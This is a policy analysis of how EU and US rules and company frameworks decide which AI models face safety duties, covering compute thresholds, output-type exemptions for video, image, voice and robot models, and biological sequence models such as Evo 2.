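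Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which puts it above the threshold even though the larger model is below it, so a developer can't tell from size alone whether a model exceeds the threshold.

Developers may instead estimate compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. An image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's A100 chips would have used roughly 10^23 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed.

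For the higher threshold, which concerns systemic risk, providers must count nearly all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. They may leave out testing, failed experiments, and the computation used to train a "parent" model, a larger model whose outputs they used to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

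### The presumption of systemic risk

A general-purpose model has systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for generality. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold for systemic risk. Meta cannot rely on the Act's concessions for open-source models here, because they do not apply to models with systemic risk.

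A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies usually know before training ends because they reserve computing capacity in advance, and under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring. Any later training by the same provider counts towards the same model, so a company can't stay under the threshold by calling each stage a new model. A separate rule covers other companies that modify the model.

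### Arguing a large model out

When notifying the European Commission, a provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, even though its training compute exceeds the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model is likely to use. The Commission then decides whether the evidence manifestly calls the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold.

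Suppose a company spends 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP training a model on mediocre data, and the model scores far below the leading ones on every benchmark. The company has a good case for exemption. Its case would be poor if the model were weak in biology but among the best at programming, because the decision is about the whole model. The procedure offers no way to remove the duties for one risk and keep them for another.

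The Commission has ruled out the argument that a provider's safeguards have already dealt with the risk. In its view, a model with such safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold.

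### Bringing a smaller model in

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

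Designation is the Act's main protection against small but dangerous models. Providers have no duty to report models below the threshold, so designation depends on someone noticing them. The Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

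### State laws in America

California's law applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law counts a model as a foundation model if its developer trained it on broad data and designed its output to be general, and if people can adapt it to many different tasks. The compute threshold is ten times the European one for systemic risk. On the Austrian estimate, Llama 3 405B would fall under the European presumption but not the California law.

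California's test of breadth resembles the European one but depends partly on what the developer designed the model to do. A company with a very large model that can do many things might argue that it never designed the model for general output. The European test leaves less room for that argument because it depends on what the model can competently do.

California's law also takes revenue into account. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law separately defines "large" frontier developers as those with annual gross revenue above $500 million, and requires them to publish a safety framework. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to change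 by regulation which developers the law covers, and an annual report to the legislature now recommends changes instead.

The California Legislature accepts in the findings of *SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

The New York and Illinois laws also regulate frontier developers, and none of the three states appears to set a minimum revenue for that basic status. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a revenue minimum among the changes that the draft federal Great American AI Act would make to the states' approach.

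Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford compliance, but it doesn't show what the company's model can do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that a laboratory with rich investors and no sales could train frontier models without having any duties under the federal draft. The competing FRONTIER Act closes this gap by applying its basic duties to any developer that passes the compute threshold and by also counting what a company spends on AI development.

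### Federal definitions, from compute to capability

The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have covered models above 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for outputs related to biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Models in those fields would not have been exempt for being narrow, but the threshold was so high that the bill would probably have reached very few specialised models. A presidential order, since revoked, had set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

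Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that dropped the requirement that a model have broad capabilities and defined an advanced system solely by a training threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill would cover a weather model trained with that much compute, but the European and Californian definitions would not.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), replaces compute with cyber capability as the test for which models are covered. It instructs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order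 Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) stresses that the order does not define the term.

This approach measures the capability that worries the government, so even a cheap, efficient model could qualify. But Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that a developer in Europe can work out its own position from the EU's published criteria, while an American developer has to wait for the government to tell it the result of a classified benchmark. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at biology and poor at hacking. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer of such a model would, for now, only miss an offer of testing.

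The American AI Security Act would make NSA review compulsory for "covered models", a term whose definition could still change in committee. If Congress used the classified benchmark to define it, developers would have a legal duty without being able to see the criteria for which models it covers. A published compute threshold would avoid that problem but bring back the weaknesses of compute as a measure.

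Company policies also depend largely on measured capability. OpenAI's automated tests are an example, although the company itself decides which releases they cover.

| Instrument | Training compute | Breadth | Revenue | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Required | Not considered | Competence at a wide range of tasks |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Required | Not considered | Decisive in rebuttal; also used in designation |
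| California | Above 10^26 operations | Required | Above $500 million for large developers | Not considered |
| 2025 federal bill | Above 10^26 operations | Not required | Not considered | Not considered |
| Executive Order 14409 | No figure | Not required | Not considered | Classified cyber benchmark |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No figure | Company's judgement | Not considered | Automated tests, then possibly red-teaming |

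### What a compute threshold misses

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would take 5 × 10^24 in 2027. A model with that ability would no longer trigger the European presumption, though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

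Distillation widens this gap. A company can spend 10^26 FLOP training a large model and then train a small one on its outputs. Under the Commission's rules, the small model's total includes the computation used to generate private training data but not the computation used to train the large model. The small model may acquire much of the large model's skill and still be well under 10^25 FLOP.

A training compute threshold also doesn't count the compute used to run a model. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks once the UK AI Security Institute lifted its token limit, with no change in the model's training compute. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on systemic risk, tells providers to consider the compute available to a model in use, but it applies only to providers whose models the definition already covers.

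Finally, total training compute doesn't show what a model was trained to do. If two models each used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a regulator who sees only that figure can't tell the one that writes advertising copy from the one trained intensively to find software flaws.

### Too many models, or too few?

The most prominent complaint in Europe is that the threshold covers too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the rules, they warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, since estimates suggest that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. They proposed raising the threshold, giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and exploring capability-based measures.

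France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission can change the figure without reopening the Act, and reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But by April it had still not committed to updating the figure, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The amendments to the Act that took effect in July left the duties for general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026).

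Changing the threshold can't address both criticisms. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed 10^25 FLOP, but raising the figure to exclude them would also exclude more of the capable models that better training methods let developers build with less compute. Lowering it to include those capable models would bring in more ordinary ones.

The Act defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time, so a higher threshold makes sense under that definition. But a model can then lose its systemic-risk status without becoming any less dangerous, because others have overtaken it. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026, it will still be able to in 2028, when a dozen better models may exist. This matters most where the older model has weaker safeguards than the newer ones.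 OpenAI's policy avoids the problem by comparing each model with the tools available in 2021.

### Why keep a simple threshold?

Unlike a capability score, a model's training compute can be known before the model exists. A regulator can therefore know that a powerful model is coming while its developer is still planning the training run, and can agree on tests and safeguards in good time.

Providers can also calculate the figure easily from records they already keep, and it is fairly hard to manipulate. A developer that wants a low score on a capability test can make a half-hearted attempt to draw out the model's abilities, and an outsider may not notice. A clear threshold also lets small companies establish in an afternoon that the duties don't cover them, without hiring a lawyer or a virologist.

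Critics who prefer to measure capability directly also have to explain who would do the measuring. A threshold would save no work if every model had to be tested thoroughly just to decide whether the testing duty applied. Defenders of compute thresholds therefore treat compute as a first filter whose mistakes are corrected afterwards, through rebuttal when it includes a weak model and through designation when it leaves out a strong one.

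This is a convincing defence of using high compute as a reason to start testing. It gives much less support for skipping tests when compute is low, because a provider has every incentive to point out that a model above the threshold is weak, but no incentive to disclose that a model below it is dangerous.

A cheap capability test could reduce that imbalance, at least for cyber. Providers of general-purpose models somewhat below 10^25 FLOP could be asked to run a standard set of short, automatically scored tasks. This would cost little compared with training, and the results would give the Commission grounds for designation. The approach is less suited to biology, where question sets are cheap but poorly predict how much a model helps in a laboratory. The Act already lets the Commission add benchmarks to the test for systemic risk, and under the Commission's guidelines, benchmarks may in future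 also help decide which models are general-purpose.

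## Can a model be excused because of what it produces, such as video or speech?

A model that only makes video cannot run commands on someone else's computer, so testing it on a simulated company network seems pointless. Developers make this kind of argument about models that the legal definitions may cover. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, but a large model that makes video from written prompts can be.

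### OpenAI's argument for Sora

Sora was a video generator that made clips of up to 20 seconds from text, images or other videos. When OpenAI released it in December 2024, the company's policy tracked four dangers: persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy (a model's ability to act without supervision). In its safety document for the release, the *Sora System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported no evidence of significant risk in cybersecurity, CBRN or autonomy. It said these risks depend on models that interact with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decision-making, all "currently beyond Sora's scope as a video-generation tool". OpenAI considered persuasion relevant because realistic video could help with impersonation, misinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information).

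Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

- The harm requires a certain kind of output, such as working code.
- The model cannot produce that output.
- No foreseeable use of the model changes this.

To show that a harm requires a certain kind of output, a developer would trace how someone could cause the harm and identify how a model could help at each step. This is easy for hacking that a model does without human help, because the model has to send commands to a computer. It is harder for biological weapons, because the help is largely information, which a model can convey through text, speech, a labelled drawing or a video demonstration. OpenAI's explanation omits this difference. A model may have scientific knowledge whatever its output, and a video generator might be able to show a procedure that it could not describe in words.

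To show that the model cannot produce the output, testers would have to try hard to obtain it. They would switch off the safeguards, ask for legible instructions, correct diagrams and accurate demonstrations, and have specialists judge the results. OpenAI commissioned extensive red-teaming for Sora, but for other purposes. Between September and December 2024, testers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generations for sexual content, violence, self-harm, illegal content and misinformation, and looked for ways around the filters. An earlier group had tested a version without the final product's safeguards. OpenAI does not report that anyone tried to extract technical instructions, so its lack of evidence about CBRN carries little weight.

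Checking the premise about foreseeable use requires listing everything that a user or another company might connect to the model. Sora's editor already used a language model to rewrite people's prompts, partly to remove the names of public figures. The product therefore contained more knowledge than the video generator alone, though nothing suggests that this made Sora dangerous. OpenAI also acknowledged that Sora's scope could change by using the word "currently" in its statement.

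OpenAI's conclusion was still probably right. A 20-second clip could not be used to break into a network, and anyone learning laboratory technique could already find longer and more reliable videos made by people. But the argument is much stronger for hacking and autonomy than for biology, and OpenAI presented it as equally strong for all three.

### Later video models

Sora 2 followed in September 2025 and added synchronised sound, including speech. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) omits the argument and does not mention cyber, biological or autonomy risks. One likely reason is that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories that spring, and persuasion was the only one it had considered relevant to Sora.

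OpenAI still handled persuasion through content rules. Red-teamers tried to produce prohibited political persuasion and to misuse people's likenesses. OpenAI then ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Its filters caught 95.5% of the prohibited political material and 98.4% of the sexual content that used a person's likeness. These figures measure how well the filters work, not how many viewers a fake would deceive if it got through.

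The soundtrack added in Sora 2 also weakens the argument for the original exemption, because a narrator in a video can read instructions aloud. Sora 2 probably adds little here to what an ordinary chatbot can write, but OpenAI did not make the argument again, even though the change in output affected it.

Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) reports findings about the company's own video generator for the risks that OpenAI had set aside. Google DeepMind found little evidence of risk from self-replication, tool use or cybersecurity, and "limited domain specific capability" in CBRN and explosives. It also found that Veo 3 could make deepfakes, though worse ones than dedicated deepfake tools. Findings are better support for an exemption than an argument about scope, but Google DeepMind doesn't describe the tests, so an outsider can't judge how hard the testers tried or what "limited"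 means.

A year later the company released a video model that is harder to excuse because of its output type. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) describes a system that combines the intelligence of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model family, with its media generators. The card mentions human and automated red-teaming against the company's content policies but gives no results for cyber or CBRN. A reader can't tell whether Google DeepMind considered such tests unnecessary or ran them and left out the results. The company did restrict editing what people say in existing videos until it better understands how to offer this safely.

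### Image models that can write

An image can carry technical instructions if its words and labels are legible and correct. By early 2025, image models were good at producing such text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator, built into the general-purpose model GPT-4o, that reliably puts text into images and "can use everything it knows" to make them. Such a generator draws on whatever chemistry or biology the language model has learned.

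OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) still uses output type to excuse the model from cyber and self-improvement tests, because image models cannot create and execute code in a way that would let attacks scale or speed up AI research. For biology, however, OpenAI's testers wrote prompts designed to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert examined the images and judged that, in limited cases, they were accurate enough to give a novice some uplift.

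OpenAI responded by treating the model as if it had High biological capability. It adapted its biological safety policy to images and applied it to all inputs and outputs. It tested the new filter on 772 images and found it about as accurate as the filters for text. OpenAI does not say how many images the expert saw, and no novice tried to use one, so the size of any uplift is unknown. The product could also search the web and reason before drawing, which may account for some of the images' accuracy. But the expert's finding is enough to refute the general claim that a model without text output cannot contribute to a biological attack.

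By September 2026 OpenAI had also dropped the cyber exemption. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, its testers took existing cyber and biology questions for language models and had the image model draw its answers. Each picture had to show the working and a final answer, but the testers graded only the final answer. Neither of the two new models reached the High threshold in either field, though OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

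This method takes little work because it reuses existing questions, and it shows that developers can test for dual-use knowledge in an unusual format. But it may underrate a model, because a single picture leaves little room for intermediate steps, while a real user could ask for a series of pictures. OpenAI published no scores, so readers cannot tell how close the models came to the thresholds.

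The company still excused both models from self-improvement tests because they cannot create and execute code. Only the inability to execute code supports the exemption, since a picture can show code that a person or a text-recognition program then copies. AI research also requires running the code, seeing what happens and trying again.

Google DeepMind has relied on tests of its language models instead. It built Gemini 3 Pro Image on Gemini 3 Pro, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) recommends the image model for clear text on posters and for intricate diagrams. Human raters gave it an Elo score of 1198 for rendering text, against 997 for its predecessor, which on the usual Elo scale means they would prefer the newer model's text about three times in four. The model still does badly with small text and long paragraphs.

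For severe risks, the card gives the result for Gemini 3 Pro, which reached none of the company's "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines these as the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) likewise clears an image model built on Gemini 3 Flash by citing tests of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro.

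Relying on tests of the underlying language model makes sense for knowledge of biology or hacking, because an image model is unlikely to have more of it than the language model it is built on. It makes less sense for manipulation, one of the areas that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers, because tests of what a language model can argue in writing don't measure how convincingly an image model can fake a photograph. Gemini 3 Pro Image also could not have been excused on the grounds that it produces only images, since Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image* page for developers lists both images and text as outputs.

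### Voice models

Speech can convey almost anything that text can, so the case for exempting a conversational voice model from biology tests is weak. Developers can reasonably run most of those tests in writing, which is easier to score. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) focused on speech, yet most of its tests for the dangers OpenAI tracks used text and images. Written tests miss abilities specific to voice, such as sounding like a particular person.

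GPT-Live-1 and its smaller version are OpenAI voice models that listen and talk at the same time and pass harder work to a text model. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model, working alone, could plausibly be High in any tracked category. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because the models did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests. OpenAI's only argument from output type was that the models cannot execute code and have little access to tools of their own, which limits the cyber risk.

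GPT-Live can pass a question to a much more capable model, which then supplies the answer. OpenAI replies that the voice product then inherits that model's safeguards, and that monitors can interrupt or end a dangerous call. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's own product, where the company controls both models. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* says outside developers can connect the voice model to GPT-6 Astra or to a third-party model, which may have no safeguards to inherit.

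Impersonation is the danger most specific to voice. OpenAI's red-teamers tested for it without the product's outer layers of protection and found early on that the models already followed the company's rules on voice cloning and impersonation. They also tested for scams and manipulation, but the card gives no separate result for these. The models may still be capable of impersonation even though they followed the rules, and the result might not hold for a voice model that anyone can download and retrain.

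A model that generates convincing speech can also help with a cyber attack, even if it writes no code. An intruder may use it to sound like an employee and persuade a help desk to reset a password. In 2024 OpenAI counted social engineering under persuasion, so it did not affect Sora's cyber exemption. OpenAI has since stopped tracking persuasion, and none of its tracked categories now clearly covers this kind of attack.

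### Robot-control models

Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a robot-control model from July 2026, takes in written instructions, camera images and the robot's position, and outputs numbers that move the robot. Google DeepMind argues in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) that the model minimises the usual content risks by "restricting its outputs to physical actions rather than text". The company's safety tests and red-teaming covered collisions, quality of motion and behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It reports no cyber or CBRN tests.

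Leaving out hacking tests is sensible. In biology, however, novices struggle with the physical work, and a robot that could reliably carry out delicate laboratory tasks might make up for an attacker's lack of practical skill. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is far from being able to do this. After additional training, it reached success rates of 53.3% and 75.6% on two kinds of robot that were new to it, and it performs poorly on tasks unlike those it has practised. The case for excusing it from biology tests depends on its limited competence, so it could weaken with each new version.

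Other robot models do produce text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page lists both text and actions as outputs of that model. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which helps robots understand their surroundings and plan, produces only text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that the model complies with content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model it is based on, but reports no cyber or CBRN tests of ER 2 itself. Google DeepMind recommends pairing its robot-control models with reasoning models of this type for safety, so a complete robot may well include a general language model.

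| Model | Output | Cyber | Biology or CBRN | Persuasion or impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Video | Excused by argument | Excused by argument | Content red-teaming |
| Sora 2 | Video with sound | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Content red-teaming |
| Veo 3 | Video with sound | Little evidence of risk | Limited capability | Deepfakes compared with other tools |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 card | Video with sound | No result given | No result given | Speech editing restricted |
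| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Images | Excused by argument | Tested; some possible uplift | Content tests |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Images | Tested; below High | Tested; below High | Content tests |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | Images and text | Language model's result | Language model's result | Language model's result, and content red-teaming |
| GPT-Live-1 | Speech and text | Judged below High | Judged below High | Impersonation red-teamed |
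| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Robot movements | No result given | No result given | No result given |

### What the European Code allows

In the EU, developers of at least those general-purpose models with systemic risk have less freedom to decide that a risk is out of scope. The Code of Practice calls for evaluations in the modalities (types of input or output, such as text, sound or images) relevant to each systemic risk. A provider can use this wording to choose the format of its tests, but it must still analyse all four specified risks.

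The provider of a large model that produces text, speech and pictures could reasonably test for hacking through text alone, because saying a command aloud adds nothing to an attack. It would need to test for manipulation through speech and pictures too, since a familiar voice or a fake photograph may convince people whom a written message would not. OpenAI's experience with Images 2.0 is a good reason to include pictures in CBRN testing.

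The wording is less clear for a model that produces only video. Its provider might argue that text is the relevant modality for cyber offence, so without text there is nothing to evaluate. In the principles at the start of the Code, Samwald and colleagues expect providers to use state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A short written argument could meet that standard for unaided hacking by a video model with no tools. OpenAI's statement about Sora and CBRN would not, because reporting no evidence of a risk does not conclusively rule it out.

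Under the same principles, providers should consider the other software that their model may be built into, where they can reasonably foresee it. A provider that sells a voice model designed to hand work to a text model can reasonably foresee that combination, so it would have to assess the two together.

### What output type can rule out

A model's output type is a good reason to skip tests for harms that require it to act on computers. A model that produces only pictures, sound or robot movements, and cannot call on tools or other models, can't take over a network or run AI experiments by itself. The exemption ends if someone connects the model to tools or other models.

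Advice is harder to rule out, because a model that produces legible text or coherent speech can explain a software flaw or display code for a person to copy. The usefulness of that advice depends on what the model knows, and an adapted question set like the one OpenAI used for Images 2.5 is a proportionate way to test this. A model that sharpens photographs or makes sound effects doesn't need this test, because it has no way to express an answer.

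Output type alone does not rule out biological risk for any model that can convey detailed information, including through diagrams or narration. A developer might still show that a particular video model is too inaccurate to teach anyone a laboratory technique, but an expert would need to review the videos.

A model's ability to produce video or speech is a reason to test it more thoroughly for manipulation and impersonation, because people tend to trust a face or voice they recognise, and a text model can't imitate either. The developers' content tests mostly measure whether filters catch forbidden material, not how often a fake deceives people or how much better it is than fakes made with other tools. Google DeepMind's comparison of Veo 3 with dedicated deepfake tools comes closest to measuring this, but it dates from May 2025 and the company gave no figures.

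## Are specialised biology models narrow enough to be excused?

A model that reads and writes only DNA cannot write software, hold a conversation or imitate a voice, so nobody needs to test it for hacking or manipulation. Its narrow scope does not excuse it from biology tests, because biology is on nearly every list of dangerous capabilities. Smith, Rose and colleagues call tools of this kind "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, yet most current legal definitions leave them out. That is sensible for a tool that checks the quality of laboratory data, but much harder to defend for one that designs new proteins or genomes.

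### What protein and genome models do

A biological AI model is trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein data rather than human language. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string using four letters, one for each type of base. A model trained on billions of these strings learns which letters tend to occur together, much as a language model does with words.

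Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* sorts these models by task. Some, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predict a protein's three-dimensional shape. Others design new proteins, predict how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, or find the stretches of DNA that control genes. A few learn general patterns that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The categories are loose, since researchers have adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict whether changing a single amino acid would stop a human protein from working.

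Genome models learn from more of an organism's DNA than protein models do. Only about 2% of human DNA encodes proteins, as *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains, and the rest includes much of the DNA that controls when and where genes are active.

Evo 2 is the best-known genome model. The Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit research organisation, built it with Stanford University, Nvidia and others, and announced it in February 2025. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it to predict the next base in a DNA sequence, as they describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. This skill has two main uses.

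The first is to judge a mutation. The model calculates how probable it finds the sequence with the mutation and without it:

score = log P(changed sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means that the mutated sequence looks much less like the DNA that evolution has preserved, which often means the mutation is harmful. Without being trained for the task, Evo 2 can use this score to assess mutations in BRCA1, a gene in which some inherited changes raise the risk of breast cancer.

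The second use is to write DNA, which Evo 2 does by continuing a sequence from its start. Brixi and colleagues had it generate a minimal bacterial genome in which nearly 70% of the genes resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the earlier Evo model. This computer comparison can't show that such a genome would work in a living cell.

### New designs for experts

A chatbot could help someone carry out a biological attack, mostly by explaining techniques or suggesting why an experiment failed. The fear is that many more people will be able to do what only specialists can do now. Evo 2 can't give this kind of instruction because it only takes in and outputs DNA sequences. Its user must already know what to ask for, how to judge the result and how to make it in a laboratory.

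The fear with a biology model is that it might let a specialist design something no specialist could before. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, a presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, identifies the main risk as faster development of new biological capabilities in the wrong hands. Far fewer people could misuse a model in this way, but the worst outcome might be more severe, because vaccines and treatments target diseases that already exist.

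Most tests and thresholds are designed with chatbots in mind. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices and known threats, so a model that helped only experts, and only with new designs, could be dangerous without reaching it. A trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices would also reveal little, since most of the participants would not know how to use Evo 2. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* observes that policymakers who called for red-teaming were thinking of attempts to get unacceptable answers out of chatbots. A genome model does not answer in words or refuse requests, so red-teamers have to look for dangerous sequences instead. They also cannot responsibly build a suspected pathogen to find out whether the design works.

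The division between novices and experts isn't absolute. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk and attributes them to language models and open-source biological tools together. A language model that operates a biology tool for the user could supply some of the skill the tool requires. Zimmer (2026), in *The New York Times*, quotes a researcher who imagines someone asking a genome model for a more lethal influenza virus. A language model connected to Evo 2 could read that request, which Evo 2 cannot do on its own.

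### How Evo 2 fares under the legal definitions

The usual formula for training compute works for Evo 2, with each base counted as one token. The full model has 40.3 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

Brixi and colleagues publish the same figure. It is more than 22 times the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission begins to suspect that a model may be general-purpose, and less than a quarter of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A smaller version, Evo 2 7B, comes out at about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the lower threshold, because it has 6.5 billion parameters. Using the rounded 7 billion in its name would put the result just above that threshold.

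Evo 2 still falls outside the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models because its output, though a string of letters, is not language in the sense the Commission meant.

Evo 2 could still count as general-purpose if its range of tasks were wide enough. The Act is more naturally read as requiring a wider range, because Evo 2's tasks all involve DNA. But a regulator could cite Brixi and colleagues, who claim "generalist" abilities for Evo 2 and stress that a single model does everything they report, from interpreting human mutations to writing yeast chromosomes. Whether it counts as general-purpose makes little difference to red-teaming, because Evo 2 is well below the threshold for systemic risk.

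American policy once treated biology separately. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their development plans, security measures and red-teaming results to the government. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* points out that this gave biological models more oversight than general-purpose ones. The order thus treated a narrow focus on biology as a reason for scrutiny, whereas the European definition treats narrowness as a reason for exemption.

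Few models were large enough to exceed the lower threshold. Soon after the order, Epoch AI compiled a dataset of nearly a hundred biological models and highlighted one that did, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations. However, more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and compute for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so many could have crossed it within a year or two.

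Epoch AI also found that the word "primarily" leaves a gap. A language model trained with 10^25 operations could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences in its training data, and they would still be a minority of that data. The model would then meet neither reporting threshold, although it might have learned as much about proteins as a specialised model that had to report. Galactica-120B, a language model for science whose training data included protein databases, was probably an example.

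President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 appeared. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The main measures since then have not restored the biological threshold. Even the 2024 federal bill, which named biology, would have covered Evo 2 only if its developers had used 44 times as much computation.

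The concern persisted after the rule ended. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan, which warns that AI in biology "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The U.S. AI Safety Institute had also acknowledged that people can misuse smaller, specialised models, but only in a footnote on what its voluntary guidance left out, so the acknowledgement imposed no duty on anyone.

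| Instrument | Evo 2's training compute | Evo 2's type | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Generates no human language | Probably not |
| EU, systemic risk | Below 10^25 FLOP | Would first have to be general-purpose | No, unless designated |
| California | Below 10^26 operations | Breadth doubtful | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | No figure | No evident hacking ability | Almost certainly not |
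| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^23 operations | Mainly biological data | Would have been, but revoked |

### What Evo 2's developers left out and tested

The Evo 2 team tested its model for misuse under voluntary commitments that protein designers had drawn up in 2024, though no law required it to. Its main precaution was to leave out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. The team wanted to publish the model openly without spreading the ability to design human viruses.

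The team then checked whether the exclusion had worked, with advice from outside experts. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in human virus proteins did not correlate with the effects measured in experiments. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from viruses that cause human disease, the output was effectively random.

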